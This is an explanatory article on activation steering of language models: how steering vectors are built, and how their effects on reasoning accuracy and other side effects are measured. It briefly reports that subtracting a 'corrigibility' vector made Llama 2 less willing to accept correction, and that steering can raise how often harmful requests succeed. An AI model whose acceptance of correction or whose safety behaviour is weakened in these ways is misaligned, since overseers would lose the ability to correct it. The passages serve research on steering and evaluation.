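# Steering the behaviour of language models while keeping their reasoning accurate

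## What does it mean to steer a model without harming its reasoning?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Steering one means changing a chosen part of its behaviour, such as how readily it refuses harmful requests or how long it works on a problem, without changing anything else. This is hard because the computation behind an unwanted habit often supports useful abilities too, so suppressing the habit can also weaken those abilities. Models that solve problems step by step are especially vulnerable, since one bad step can make the final answer wrong.

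### From tokens to a chain of thought

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, has 28 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. In each layer, an attention mechanism adds information from earlier tokens to the hidden state, and a small neural network adds an output computed from the token's own state. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that, after the last layer, a learned matrix turns the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and another function turns the scores into next-token probabilities. The program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

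Reasoning models use the same loop but write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers make them mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and whatever led to correct answers is strengthened. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary models question their own work only occasionally, and that reinforcement learning makes them do it far more often.

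Reasoning models can check their work far more than a problem requires. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, compare two related Microsoft models on the sum 45 + 78 + 23 + 91 + 67 + 34 + 89 + 12. Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model, added the numbers from left to right and got 439 in 272 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning also got 439, but used 4,837 tokens. It checked each addition as it went, repeated the whole calculation, then regrouped the numbers and added them again.

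Suppose a developer wants this model to check its sums less often. On average, it seems that little would be lost. Long and colleagues had GPT-5 label the re-checks in reasoning models' solutions to mathematics problems, and about 85–95% only confirmed what the model had already worked out. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five reasoning models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer.

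Some of the remaining checks catch errors. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, reproduces a solution in which Qwen3-1.7B computes the area of a quadrilateral as 624, then starts a new paragraph with "But" and concludes that the coordinates must be wrong because the problem gives the area as 288. The model went on to solve the problem. A method that suppressed every such paragraph would have suppressed this one. In the opposite case, which *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) labels harmful overthinking, a model reaches the correct answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. Fewer checks could therefore lower or raise accuracy, so the effect has to be measured.

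### Four places to intervene

The developer can steer the model by changing its hidden states, its prompt, how its outputs are selected, or its weights (the numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model runs).

To act on the hidden states, software adds a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the hidden state at a chosen layer while the model is writing:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

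Here $h$ is the hidden state, $v$ the vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. Each layer already adds its output to the hidden state, and steering adds the scaled vector in the same way. Vitenko added such a vector at paragraph breaks, where a re-check would typically begin.

Steering a model through its prompt means telling it what to do or showing it worked examples of the desired behaviour. Vitenko used the instruction "Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations." Prompting needs no access to the model's internals, so it is the natural baseline for more elaborate methods.

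One can also change only how tokens are picked, without altering the prompt or the hidden states. For example, a word ban sets the probability of "Wait" and similar openers to zero. Other methods stop the chain of thought once confidence in a trial answer is high enough, or generate several candidate texts and keep the best.

Changing the weights takes further training, usually with a teacher model that supplies the training targets and a student model that learns to match them. To fix the over-checking, a developer could collect correct solutions with few re-checks from a teacher and train the student to reproduce them. The teacher may be a larger model, or a copy of the student that is given extra information or run with a steering vector. After training, the new behaviour is stored in the student's weights, so nobody has to intervene while the student runs.

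These interventions act on quite different objects. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, note that one can still compare them through the probability distributions over outputs that they produce. The standard measure of how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The sum runs over every token $x$ that could come next. Imagine that after "45 + 78 = 123" there are only two candidates, "Next" and "Wait". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives each 0.5. Then

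$$D(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student}) = 0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

If the student also moved to 0.9 and 0.1, both logarithms would be zero, and so would the divergence. The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping the student and teacher in the original example gives 0.511. Training can minimise the divergence. Researchers can also use it to gauge side effects by comparing a model's probabilities on text unrelated to the target behaviour before and after an intervention. The divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed, but not whether the change is for the worse. For example, it can increase because a model now writes "Then" where it used to write "Next", even though the model's arithmetic is still correct.

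### Control and accuracy

An intervention should be judged on both control, meaning how reliably the target behaviour appears or disappears as intended, and accuracy on reasoning tasks. Control alone is not enough. If the goal is to stop a model from re-checking its work, a model that never re-checks because it has stopped making sense would score perfectly. Cai and colleagues therefore count an intervention as successful only if the behaviour falls in an acceptable range and the model's usefulness stays above a minimum. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also counts damage to language quality, safety and reliability as side effects.

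Control over a model's behaviour is hard to measure. Vitenko counted paragraphs whose first sentence contains one of 13 English doubt markers, such as "Wait" or "Hmm". This count misses checks that come without a marker, and in one example, banning the doubt words led the model to do its checking in Chinese. The count can also hide differences between steering vectors. In a small test, two vectors each removed about 90% of the marked paragraphs, but one cut the median length of the reasoning by 55% and the other by only 27%.

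Accuracy is simpler, being the share of questions with a correct final answer. Five question sets, or benchmarks, come up again and again:

- GSM8K consists of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them for testing. In a typical one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May, and the model has to find the total (72).
- MATH-500 is a standard selection of 500 questions from the test part of MATH, a collection of school competition problems in five levels of difficulty.
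- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has two papers of 15 problems a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, is a hard high-school competition, and benchmarks usually take 30 problems from its February round.
- MMLU has some 14,000 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from school science to law and medicine, and depends on knowledge as much as on reasoning.

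The competition sets are so small that one problem in a 30-problem AIME set is worth 3.3 percentage points. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) therefore draw four answers to each question in *MathArena* and average the results.

The easier sets have a different weakness, which is that they can hide damage to a strong model's reasoning. Vitenko applied the steering vector to Qwen3-8B, a larger version of the 1.7B model. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points on 400 MATH questions, of which the model normally solves 97.8%, but by 3.2 points on 128 competition problems, where it normally solves 72.7%. Accuracy on the MATH questions had plenty of room to fall, but they demand so little of the 8B model that it can still answer them when somewhat weakened. The 1.7B model shows the same pattern within MATH-500. Its accuracy fell by about 3 points overall, with no loss on level 1 questions and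 a loss of 8.2 points on level 5.

Near-ceiling scores are common. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that on 29 of them the best models' scores were so close that they barely distinguished the models. However, whether scores on a benchmark are near the ceiling depends on the model. AIME 2025 is hard for a model with 1.7 billion weights, but GPT-5 scored 95% on it in 2025.

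### When is accuracy preserved?

Suppose the developer has found a way to make the model check less, and runs the old and new versions on the same 400 questions. The new version gets 14 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 8 right that the old one got wrong. The net loss is 6 correct answers, or 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

A different set of 400 questions would have given a somewhat different count, so a careful experimenter reports a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives a usable formula. With $b$ answers lost, $c$ gained and $n$ questions, the standard error of the change is

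$$\frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (c-b)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{22 - 0.09}}{400} \approx 0.0117$$

or 1.17 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of −1.5, from about −3.8 to +0.8. (On a set as small as AIME this approximation breaks down; *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it below a few hundred questions.)

The interval includes zero. By an exact test, if each of the 22 changed answers had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would occur about 29% of the time. The loss is therefore not statistically significant, but that does not establish that the method preserves accuracy.

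The test did not prove a loss, but that does not show there was none. The data fit a true loss of 3 points as well as they fit no loss, because both are equally far from the observed −1.5. To check whether an experiment rules out a loss large enough to matter, medical researchers use a non-inferiority trial, which was developed for treatments that might be slightly less effective than the standard one but safer or cheaper. Before the experiment, they set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they will tolerate. The new treatment passes only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. With a margin of −2 points, the example fails because its interval reaches down to −3.8.

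*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, reports a result as "no difference detected" if its interval contains zero and it has not passed an equivalence test. It never treats such a result as evidence that two methods are equally good. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a survey that found the same mistake in medical research. Of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence, 59 had claimed it based on a non-significant difference.

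The two tests can disagree in either direction. The table shows the worked example and three of Vitenko's results for Qwen3-1.7B, with a margin of −2 points fixed in advance. The "main vector" is the one Vitenko proposes, and the "comparison vector" is more conventional.

| Case | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Loss statistically clear? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison vector, 997 easy GSM8K questions | −0.30 | −0.72 to +0.12 | no | yes |
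| Main vector, the same questions | −0.78 | −1.29 to −0.27 | yes | yes |
| Worked example, 400 questions | −1.5 | −3.8 to +0.8 | no | no |
| Main vector, MATH-500 | −3.05 | −4.40 to −1.70 | yes | no |

The main vector causes a real loss on the easy questions, but it still passes the test because the test allows small losses.

Failing the margin test does not prove harm either. If the 22 changed answers in the example had split evenly, with 11 lost and 11 gained, the interval would have run from −2.3 to +2.3, and the method would have failed despite no observed loss. At that rate of change, an even split needs about 530 questions to pass, and an observed loss of 1.5 points needs about 8,400 questions. *CoVeR* (2026), a study of question-answering systems with a 2-point margin, reports that one of its datasets failed a stricter 1-point check because the test had limited precision, not because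 there was an observed loss.

The choice of margin is a judgement. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* chose 2 points because its test sets could not detect smaller differences, and it advises a smaller margin wherever a wrong answer has serious consequences.

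## How is a steering vector built and applied?

A steering vector is usually the average hidden state when the target behaviour is present minus the average when it is absent. Building one requires only some runs of the model and a subtraction, with no training. The developer still has to decide which examples to use, where to record the hidden states and how strongly to apply the vector.

### The standard recipe

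The developer first collects two sets of text, one with the behaviour and one without. For the model that checks its sums too often, the first set could contain passages where it re-checks a result, and the second could contain passages where it moves on. Any other consistent difference between the sets also ends up in the vector. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such a difference in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, they drew about 90% of the examples from one cluster of topics. This lowered the score of a vector built from averages from 0.565 to 0.306, on a scale that runs to 2. The vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When they filtered out directions along which the other concepts also varied, the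 score recovered to 0.543.

Next, the developer runs the model on every example and records the hidden state at one layer and at chosen tokens. Developers usually choose a middle layer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) compared early, middle and late layers and found the early ones more erratic. The choice of token matters too. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model drops one approach and tries another. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the best vectors came from hidden states 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence, so the computation that leads to a change of approach apparently starts before the word "Wait" appears.

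The developer then averages each set, subtracts one average from the other and divides by the length of the result:

$$v = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two averages, and the double bars mean length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The vector $v$ therefore has length 1 and represents only a direction.

Finally, while the model generates text, software adds the vector at the chosen layer:

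$$h' = h + \alpha \|h\| v$$

Compared with the simpler $h' = h + \alpha v$, this version also multiplies by the length of the current hidden state.

### A worked example

Two numbers per hidden state are enough to show the arithmetic, though real hidden states contain thousands. Suppose the states with the behaviour are (3, 1) and (5, 1), and those without it are (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so the difference is (3, −1). Dividing the difference by its length, √10 (about 3.16), gives $v \approx (0.949, -0.316)$.

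Now the model reaches the state (3, 4), which has length 5. With $\alpha = 0.5$,

$$h' = (3, 4) + 0.5 \times 5 \times (0.949, -0.316) \approx (5.37, 3.21)$$

The push has length 2.5, half the length of the state. Without the factor $\|h\|$, it would have length 0.5, and the result would be about (3.47, 3.84). A push of that size is 10% of this state's length, but it would be only 1% for a state of length 50. An unscaled $\alpha$ therefore has a much larger relative effect on short hidden states than on long ones.

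Hidden-state lengths do differ this much in practice. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports typical lengths of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24 of a model with 2 billion weights. An unscaled push of length 37.5 would be half the typical length at layer 22 and a fifth at layer 24. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) therefore compares interventions by the ratio $\|h' - h\| / \|h\|$, which equals $\alpha$ in the scaled formula. Scaling by length also fits evidence that hidden states encode concepts mainly in their direction. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), probes identified concepts about equally well after the hidden states were shrunk to unit length, while probes given only the length did little better than guessing.

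Scaling the push to the length of the hidden states does not make layers interchangeable, however. In *Look Before You Steer*, pushes scaled this way were about 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and they made the text incoherent.

Values of $\alpha$ are hard to compare across papers, because $\alpha$ is scaled by the length of the state in some papers, by an average length in others and not at all in the rest.

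### Other ways to find a direction

This method grew out of a simpler one that needs only one pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-2-XL on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of hidden states from the first, and added the difference to the hidden states near the start of a new prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The subtraction matters, because in one trial with a blank in place of "Hate", the continuation stayed hostile. A similar vector for weddings produced wedding-related words in over 90% of texts, compared with about 2% without it. But a vector made from a single pair also captures any other differences between the two prompts. It may also not work in other models, as the vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" worked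 in GPT-2-XL but failed in a Llama model.

Using many pairs averages out some of this noise. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with one answer that showed a behaviour and one that showed its opposite. Most came from existing Anthropic datasets, and GPT-4 generated the rest. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Each question yields two prompts, identical except for the final letter, A or B. The researchers recorded the hidden state at that letter, averaged the differences between paired prompts over the whole set to get the vector, and added it at every token after the user's prompt.

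They tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, with 50 new questions for each. In the 13-billion-weight version, adding the vector for accepting correction by developers raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, should have raised the probability of the sycophantic answer but slightly lowered it, from 0.63 to 0.60. On a two-option version of MMLU with 570 questions, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Larger steering strengths visibly degraded free-form text.

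One problem with recording at the answer letter is that the experimenter supplies the letter, and the model may not write an answer that agrees with it. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about secretly keeping a newly discovered gold deposit. They appended the letter for keeping it and also added the wealth-seeking vector, but Llama 2 still advised against keeping the gold. The hidden state at the letter was evidently a poor guide to what the model would write.

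Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimisation, searches for the vector directly. Each training example has a question, a full response $r_T$ that shows the target behaviour and a full response $r_O$ that shows the opposite. Starting from a vector of zeros, an optimiser adjusts $v$ to minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\left(d\beta \log\frac{\pi(r_T \mid h + dv)}{\pi(r_T \mid h)} - d\beta \log\frac{\pi(r_O \mid h + dv)}{\pi(r_O \mid h)}\right)$$

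Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a response, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. The sign $d$ is randomly +1 or −1. With $d = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the loss is 0.69 when $v = 0$, because both ratios are 1. It drops to 0.22 if the vector doubles the probability of $r_T$ and halves that of $r_O$. When $d$ is −1, the loss is lower if subtracting the vector favours $r_O$, so the same vector learns to work in both directions. This method needs repeated gradient computations, whereas a difference of means needs only ordinary runs of the model.

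A probe's weights also define a direction, but a probe only learns to tell two sets apart, which can take less information than describing how they differ. In the worked example, a line halfway between the closest opposing states separates all four states using only the first number, so its weights point along (1, 0). The difference of means also lowers the second number. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) compared directions from probes, means and optimisation in a small arithmetic model. In much of the network, the optimised vector was barely more similar to the other two than a random vector would be. Probes could predict whether an answer would be correct, but none of the vectors reliably made answers correct.

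The remaining source of directions is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a large dictionary of directions, or features:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i f_i$$

The vector $b$ is a constant, each $f_i$ is a feature, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. Training forces nearly all the $z_i$ to zero, so each state uses only a few features, and ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Training the dictionary requires no labelled examples, but someone still has to find the right feature in it. These features did poorly in early AxBench results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, once they used labelled data to select and name the features. At least part of the earlier weakness therefore came from how the features were selected.

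### Adding, removing and checking against noise

To suppress a behaviour, one can subtract its vector, which is addition with a negative $\alpha$, or remove the direction altogether. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses addition to induce refusals and removal to suppress them. Removal follows the formula

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)v$$

The product $h \cdot v$ measures how far the state extends along $v$. For the state (3, 4) in the worked example, it is 1.58, and removing this component gives (1.5, 4.5). Subtraction at $\alpha = 0.5$ overshoots, giving about (0.63, 4.79), whose component along $v$ is −0.92.

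Addition and subtraction change the state by the same amount whether or not the behaviour is already present, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out. Removal adapts to each state and needs no strength setting, but it can only set the component along $v$ to zero, which is not always the normal level when the behaviour is absent. In the example, the states without the behaviour average 0.32 along $v$, so removal takes the state slightly past that average.

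A large enough push in any direction will disturb the model, whatever the operation, so experimenters need to repeat the test with a random vector of equal size. In Qwen3-1.7B, whose hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of only about ±0.02 with the steering vector. Since the two vectors are the same size but point in nearly unrelated directions, a difference in their effects must come from the direction.

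Ward and colleagues found that random noise alone made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B write "Wait" more often, in text that still seemed coherent. Without this control, some of the increase from their backtracking vector would have looked like an effect of its direction. The vector had a much larger effect than the noise, and it also had a larger effect than the average hidden state, an amplified copy of the current state and vectors for two other behaviours.

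Measuring the total change in output can't replace this comparison. When Turner and colleagues matched a random vector to the length of their anger vector, the random vector changed GPT-2-XL's next-token probabilities more, as measured by KL divergence, even though the anger vector made the text angrier. The same control helps explain losses of accuracy, because if a random vector lowers accuracy as much as the steering vector does, suppressing the behaviour may not be the cause.

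### Directions for backtracking, uncertainty and example-testing

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to habits of reasoning in three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. DeepSeek had trained these models on the outputs of its much larger R1. Two are built on Qwen models with 1.5 and 14 billion weights, and one on a Llama model with 8 billion.

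They first read 100 reasoning chains from R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, and sorted the contents into six kinds. Two of these, restating the task and drawing deductions, were about as common in ordinary models, so they left them out. The other four were backtracking, stating uncertainty, testing a hypothesis on an example, and bringing in outside knowledge. One of their illustrations is a riddle about something that has cities but no houses. A model that tries "a city without residential buildings" is testing an example. When it continues with "Wait" and considers something that merely displays cities, it is backtracking. (The answer is a map.)

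The data came from 500 tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. The distilled models answered the tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the passages in each reasoning chain. The positive average for each behaviour used up to 10 tokens of each passage labelled with that behaviour, plus the token just before the passage, to include the point where the behaviour starts.

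The second average covered the whole dataset, not just text without the behaviour. This is less of a departure from the recipe than it seems. If a share $p$ of the states in the overall average shows the behaviour, then

$$\mu_+ - \mu_{\text{all}} = (1 - p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

as long as all the averages weight the states in the same way. The direction is unchanged and only the length shrinks. In the worked example, the overall average is (2.5, 1.5), and the difference is (1.5, −0.5), exactly half of (3, −1). Venhoff and colleagues then rescaled each vector to the length of the average hidden state at its layer, so the length lost at this step did not matter.

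They built a candidate vector at every layer and had to choose among them. Adding each one and rerunning the model would have been slow, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a gradient:

$$\Delta L \approx u^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Here $u$ is the candidate vector, $a$ is the hidden state just before a labelled passage, and $L$ measures the change in the next-token probabilities. The gradient gives how fast $L$ changes in each dimension of $a$, and the product combines these rates into an estimate of the change in $L$ along $u$. The estimates peaked in the middle layers. The researchers excluded early layers where the vectors mostly resembled particular tokens, and chose layer 12 for the Llama model, layers 15 to 18 for the smaller Qwen model and layers 24 to 29 for the larger one.

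Across the distilled models, adding a vector made its behaviour more common on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common. Most of the vectors pointed in clearly different directions, but those for uncertainty and backtracking were moderately similar, so steering along one also steers partly along the other.

The experiment is good evidence that steering can control a model's behaviour, with some reservations. The labels came from GPT-4o, which sometimes missed a behaviour or marked one that was not there. The experiment also doesn't show how steering affected accuracy, because the evaluation counted behaviours rather than correct answers and responses stopped at 1,000 tokens, far short of the 4,837 that Phi-4-reasoning used on a single sum.

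Ward and colleagues later showed that the backtracking direction is only part of the mechanism. They built a vector from the hidden states of the original Llama model, before any training on R1's outputs, and it still made the distilled model backtrack. Its cosine similarity with the distilled model's own vector was 0.74. Neither vector made the original model backtrack, so training seems to have made an existing direction trigger a new behaviour. The direction was also present through much of the distilled model's text, whether or not there was backtracking nearby, so it does not reliably show when the model will backtrack.

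### Selecting features for a reasoning strategy

Sentences in which a model backtracks often contain doubt and verification too, so an average over them mixes several behaviours. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, tried to avoid this by using single sparse autoencoder features. Their method, SAE-Steering, covers five strategies: understanding the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying a result by another method, and reasoning from a hypothesis. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on the last layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and of Qwen3-8B.

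Testing every feature would take too long, so the selection has two stages. The first multiplies each feature by the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, which shows which tokens the feature promotes. Fang and colleagues kept a feature if at least two of its ten most promoted tokens were keywords for the strategy, each with a contribution above 0.1. That left 143 features for the Llama model and 357 for Qwen3-8B, less than 1% of the dictionary.

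The second stage tests the remaining features. The model continued each of 50 partly finished solutions to old AIME problems for 512 tokens, once normally and once with a feature added at every step. GPT-4o judged whether the steered text showed the strategy more explicitly, and the feature with the highest success rate was chosen. The strength started high and was lowered until the text stopped repeating itself.

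They then tested the winners on 200 responses to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and 200 responses to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Three language models voted on each comparison. The table gives the share of successes, averaged over both models and all five strategies. The difference-of-means vectors follow the method of Venhoff and colleagues.

| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
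| Raising the scores of strategy keywords | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Inserting an instruction into the reasoning | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| SAE-Steering | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Fang and colleagues summarise the gain over existing methods as more than 15%. In the table, the lead over difference-of-means vectors is 14 percentage points on AIME and 15 on GPQA, or a little over 20% in relative terms. The gain is also uneven. In the Llama model, success on GPQA rose from 0.52 to 0.93 for verification by another method but stayed at 0.90 for planning, and success on AIME rose only from 0.67 to 0.69 for backtracking.

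One example suggests that the features do more than insert the keywords used to select them in the first stage. When the experimenters raised the score of "another" directly, the model wrote the word but kept testing values of the same variable. When they added the feature instead, the model started looking for a different approach. In a preliminary test, subtracting features made their strategies 30% less frequent and the reasoning 14% shorter.

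Fang and colleagues also tested whether steering could correct mistakes, since a vote that a strategy is more visible doesn't show that the reasoning is better. They took wrong answers from MATH-500, AIME 2025 and GPQA, inserted "wait" at the end of the reasoning and let the model continue. A separately trained classifier chose which strategy to apply. Across the two models and three benchmarks, steering corrected on average 7 percentage points more of these answers than inserting "wait" alone, and 5 points more than difference-of-means vectors. The best result was on MATH-500 with the Llama model, where steering corrected 33% of the errors, compared with 21% for "wait" alone.

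This 7-point gain was measured only on questions the model had already got wrong. If a model misses 20% of a benchmark, correcting 7 more of every 100 errors raises its overall accuracy by 1.4 points. In practice, nobody knows which answers are wrong, so the extra reasoning would also run on correct ones and could make some of them wrong. The test included no correct answers, so it could not measure how often that happens.

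## How much accuracy does activation steering cost?

Activation steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it runs, can lower accuracy by anywhere from no measurable amount to about 20 percentage points. Experiments published in 2026 span this range, sometimes with the same model and benchmark. Much of the variation is related to how strongly the experimenters steered the model and how much text it had to write before they scored its answer.

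The broadest comparison so far is SteerScope, an evaluation suite that Yang, Jiang and colleagues presented in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026). It covers 23 methods on two of Google's models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it. Nineteen of the methods act on hidden states. The other four are baselines, two using prompts and two using fine-tuning.

### Eleven side effects in one number

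SteerScope builds on AxBench, a benchmark from 2025 in which the model has to work a given concept into answers on unrelated subjects. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept ($C$), how closely it relates to the user's instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). AxBench combines the ratings in a harmonic mean:

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. The formula penalises gibberish and answers that ignore the question, but a fluent answer on the right topic can still get full marks even if its arithmetic is wrong.

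Yang and colleagues kept these ratings, used 500 concepts, and added standard benchmarks, for a total of 15 metrics. One measures how well the steering works, eleven measure side effects, and three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples. The side-effect metrics include the relevance and fluency ratings, and accuracy on MMLU, MATH, SuperGLUE (language understanding) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check. The other four are two measures of social bias, the share of harmful requests that succeed, and the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

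To combine metrics with different scales, the researchers convert each change into a fraction of the metric's range:

$$d = \frac{x_0 - x_\alpha}{s}$$

Here $x_0$ is the score without steering, $x_\alpha$ is the score at steering strength $\alpha$, and $s$ is the score's range, which is 2 for relevance and fluency and 1 for everything else. Where a lower score is better, as with harmful requests that succeed, the order of subtraction is reversed. The composite side effect is the average of the eleven values of $d$, each of which is an average over concepts.

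The composite can be small even when accuracy on one benchmark falls a lot. Suppose steering lowers fluency from 1.9 to 1.7, lowers MATH accuracy from 80% to 70%, raises the success rate of harmful requests from 5% to 15%, and changes nothing else. Each change gives $d = 0.10$, so the composite is 0.30/11, or about 0.027. The 10-point loss on MATH contributes only about 0.009 of that.

Most earlier comparisons tested each method at a single strength, which can make a method look harmless because it was only applied weakly. Yang and colleagues ran most of the adjustable methods at 14 strengths and plotted the composite against concept expression, so readers can compare the side effects of two methods when both express the concept equally.

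### A written prompt as the baseline

In the strongest baseline, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a short instruction for each concept, telling the model to bring the concept into every answer, and the software places it before the user's request. On both Gemma models, no activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than these prompts without also having a larger composite side effect. As steering strength increased, concept expression and side effects generally rose together.

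Activation methods could still steer more strongly than the prompt, but with side effects. The most effective was A-PSR, which learns a direction at every layer and adjusts the steering strength at each token. At the strength with the best AxBench score, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. A-PSR beat the prompt by AxBench's formula in a test of the 9B model with 50 concepts and English instructions, raising the combined score by 1.18, compared with 1.03 for the prompt. The prompt looks better only when the side effects that AxBench leaves out are also counted.

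Weighting the eleven metrics equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues recomputed the composite with a million random sets of weights. In 99.8% of the draws on the 2B model and 99.9% on the 9B model, no other method at any strength had both a stronger effect and a smaller composite than the prompt. When they drew weights concentrated on a few metrics, those shares dropped to 88.6% and 92.1%. The prompt's advantage is therefore robust for someone who cares about all the side effects, but less certain for someone who cares only about accuracy in mathematics.

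The paper plots MATH and MMLU accuracy for every method without tabulating the values, but its other numbers allow a rough estimate of how A-PSR's damage is split across the metrics. A composite of 0.12 means that the eleven values of $d$ add up to about 1.32. In the 50-concept test on the 9B model, A-PSR lost 0.20 points of relevance and 0.10 of fluency, which would account for only 0.15 of this sum. If the full set of concepts behaves similarly, the nine benchmark metrics would account for the rest, having worsened by an average of about 13 percentage points. Those nine include bias and refusals, so this is not an estimate for MATH or MMLU alone.

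On the 2B model, some methods raised MMLU accuracy at low steering strengths. The gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the steering direction. If any slight disturbance improved accuracy, steering in the reverse direction should have improved it too, so the gains more likely came from some link between the added concepts and what MMLU tests.

### Learned interventions and averages

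At the same level of concept expression, methods that trained their intervention generally had smaller side effects than methods that computed it from averages or other statistics. The table shows part of the evidence for the 9B model. Values are changes from the unsteered model on the 0-to-2 scales, and "other" is the average over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other |
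|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| A-PSR (learned) | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| LoReFT (learned) | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| RePS (learned) | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Main direction of variation (PCA) | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

In English, the difference of means achieved about a third of A-PSR's concept gain and lost nearly twice as much relevance.

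Yang and colleagues suggest that training helps because it provides feedback on the text the steered model produces. Their training examples are full answers that express the concept while responding to an instruction. A vector that makes the model ramble also makes those answers less probable, so the optimiser moves away from it. Computing a difference of means doesn't involve running the steered model, so it doesn't rule out a direction that wrecks the text. Training a linear probe provides no such feedback either, and the probes gained just 0.23 in English, which fits this account.

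However, the learned methods, A-PSR and LoRA, needed more examples to approach their full effect. The difference of means had a smaller effect overall, but kept a relatively large share of it with only a few examples.

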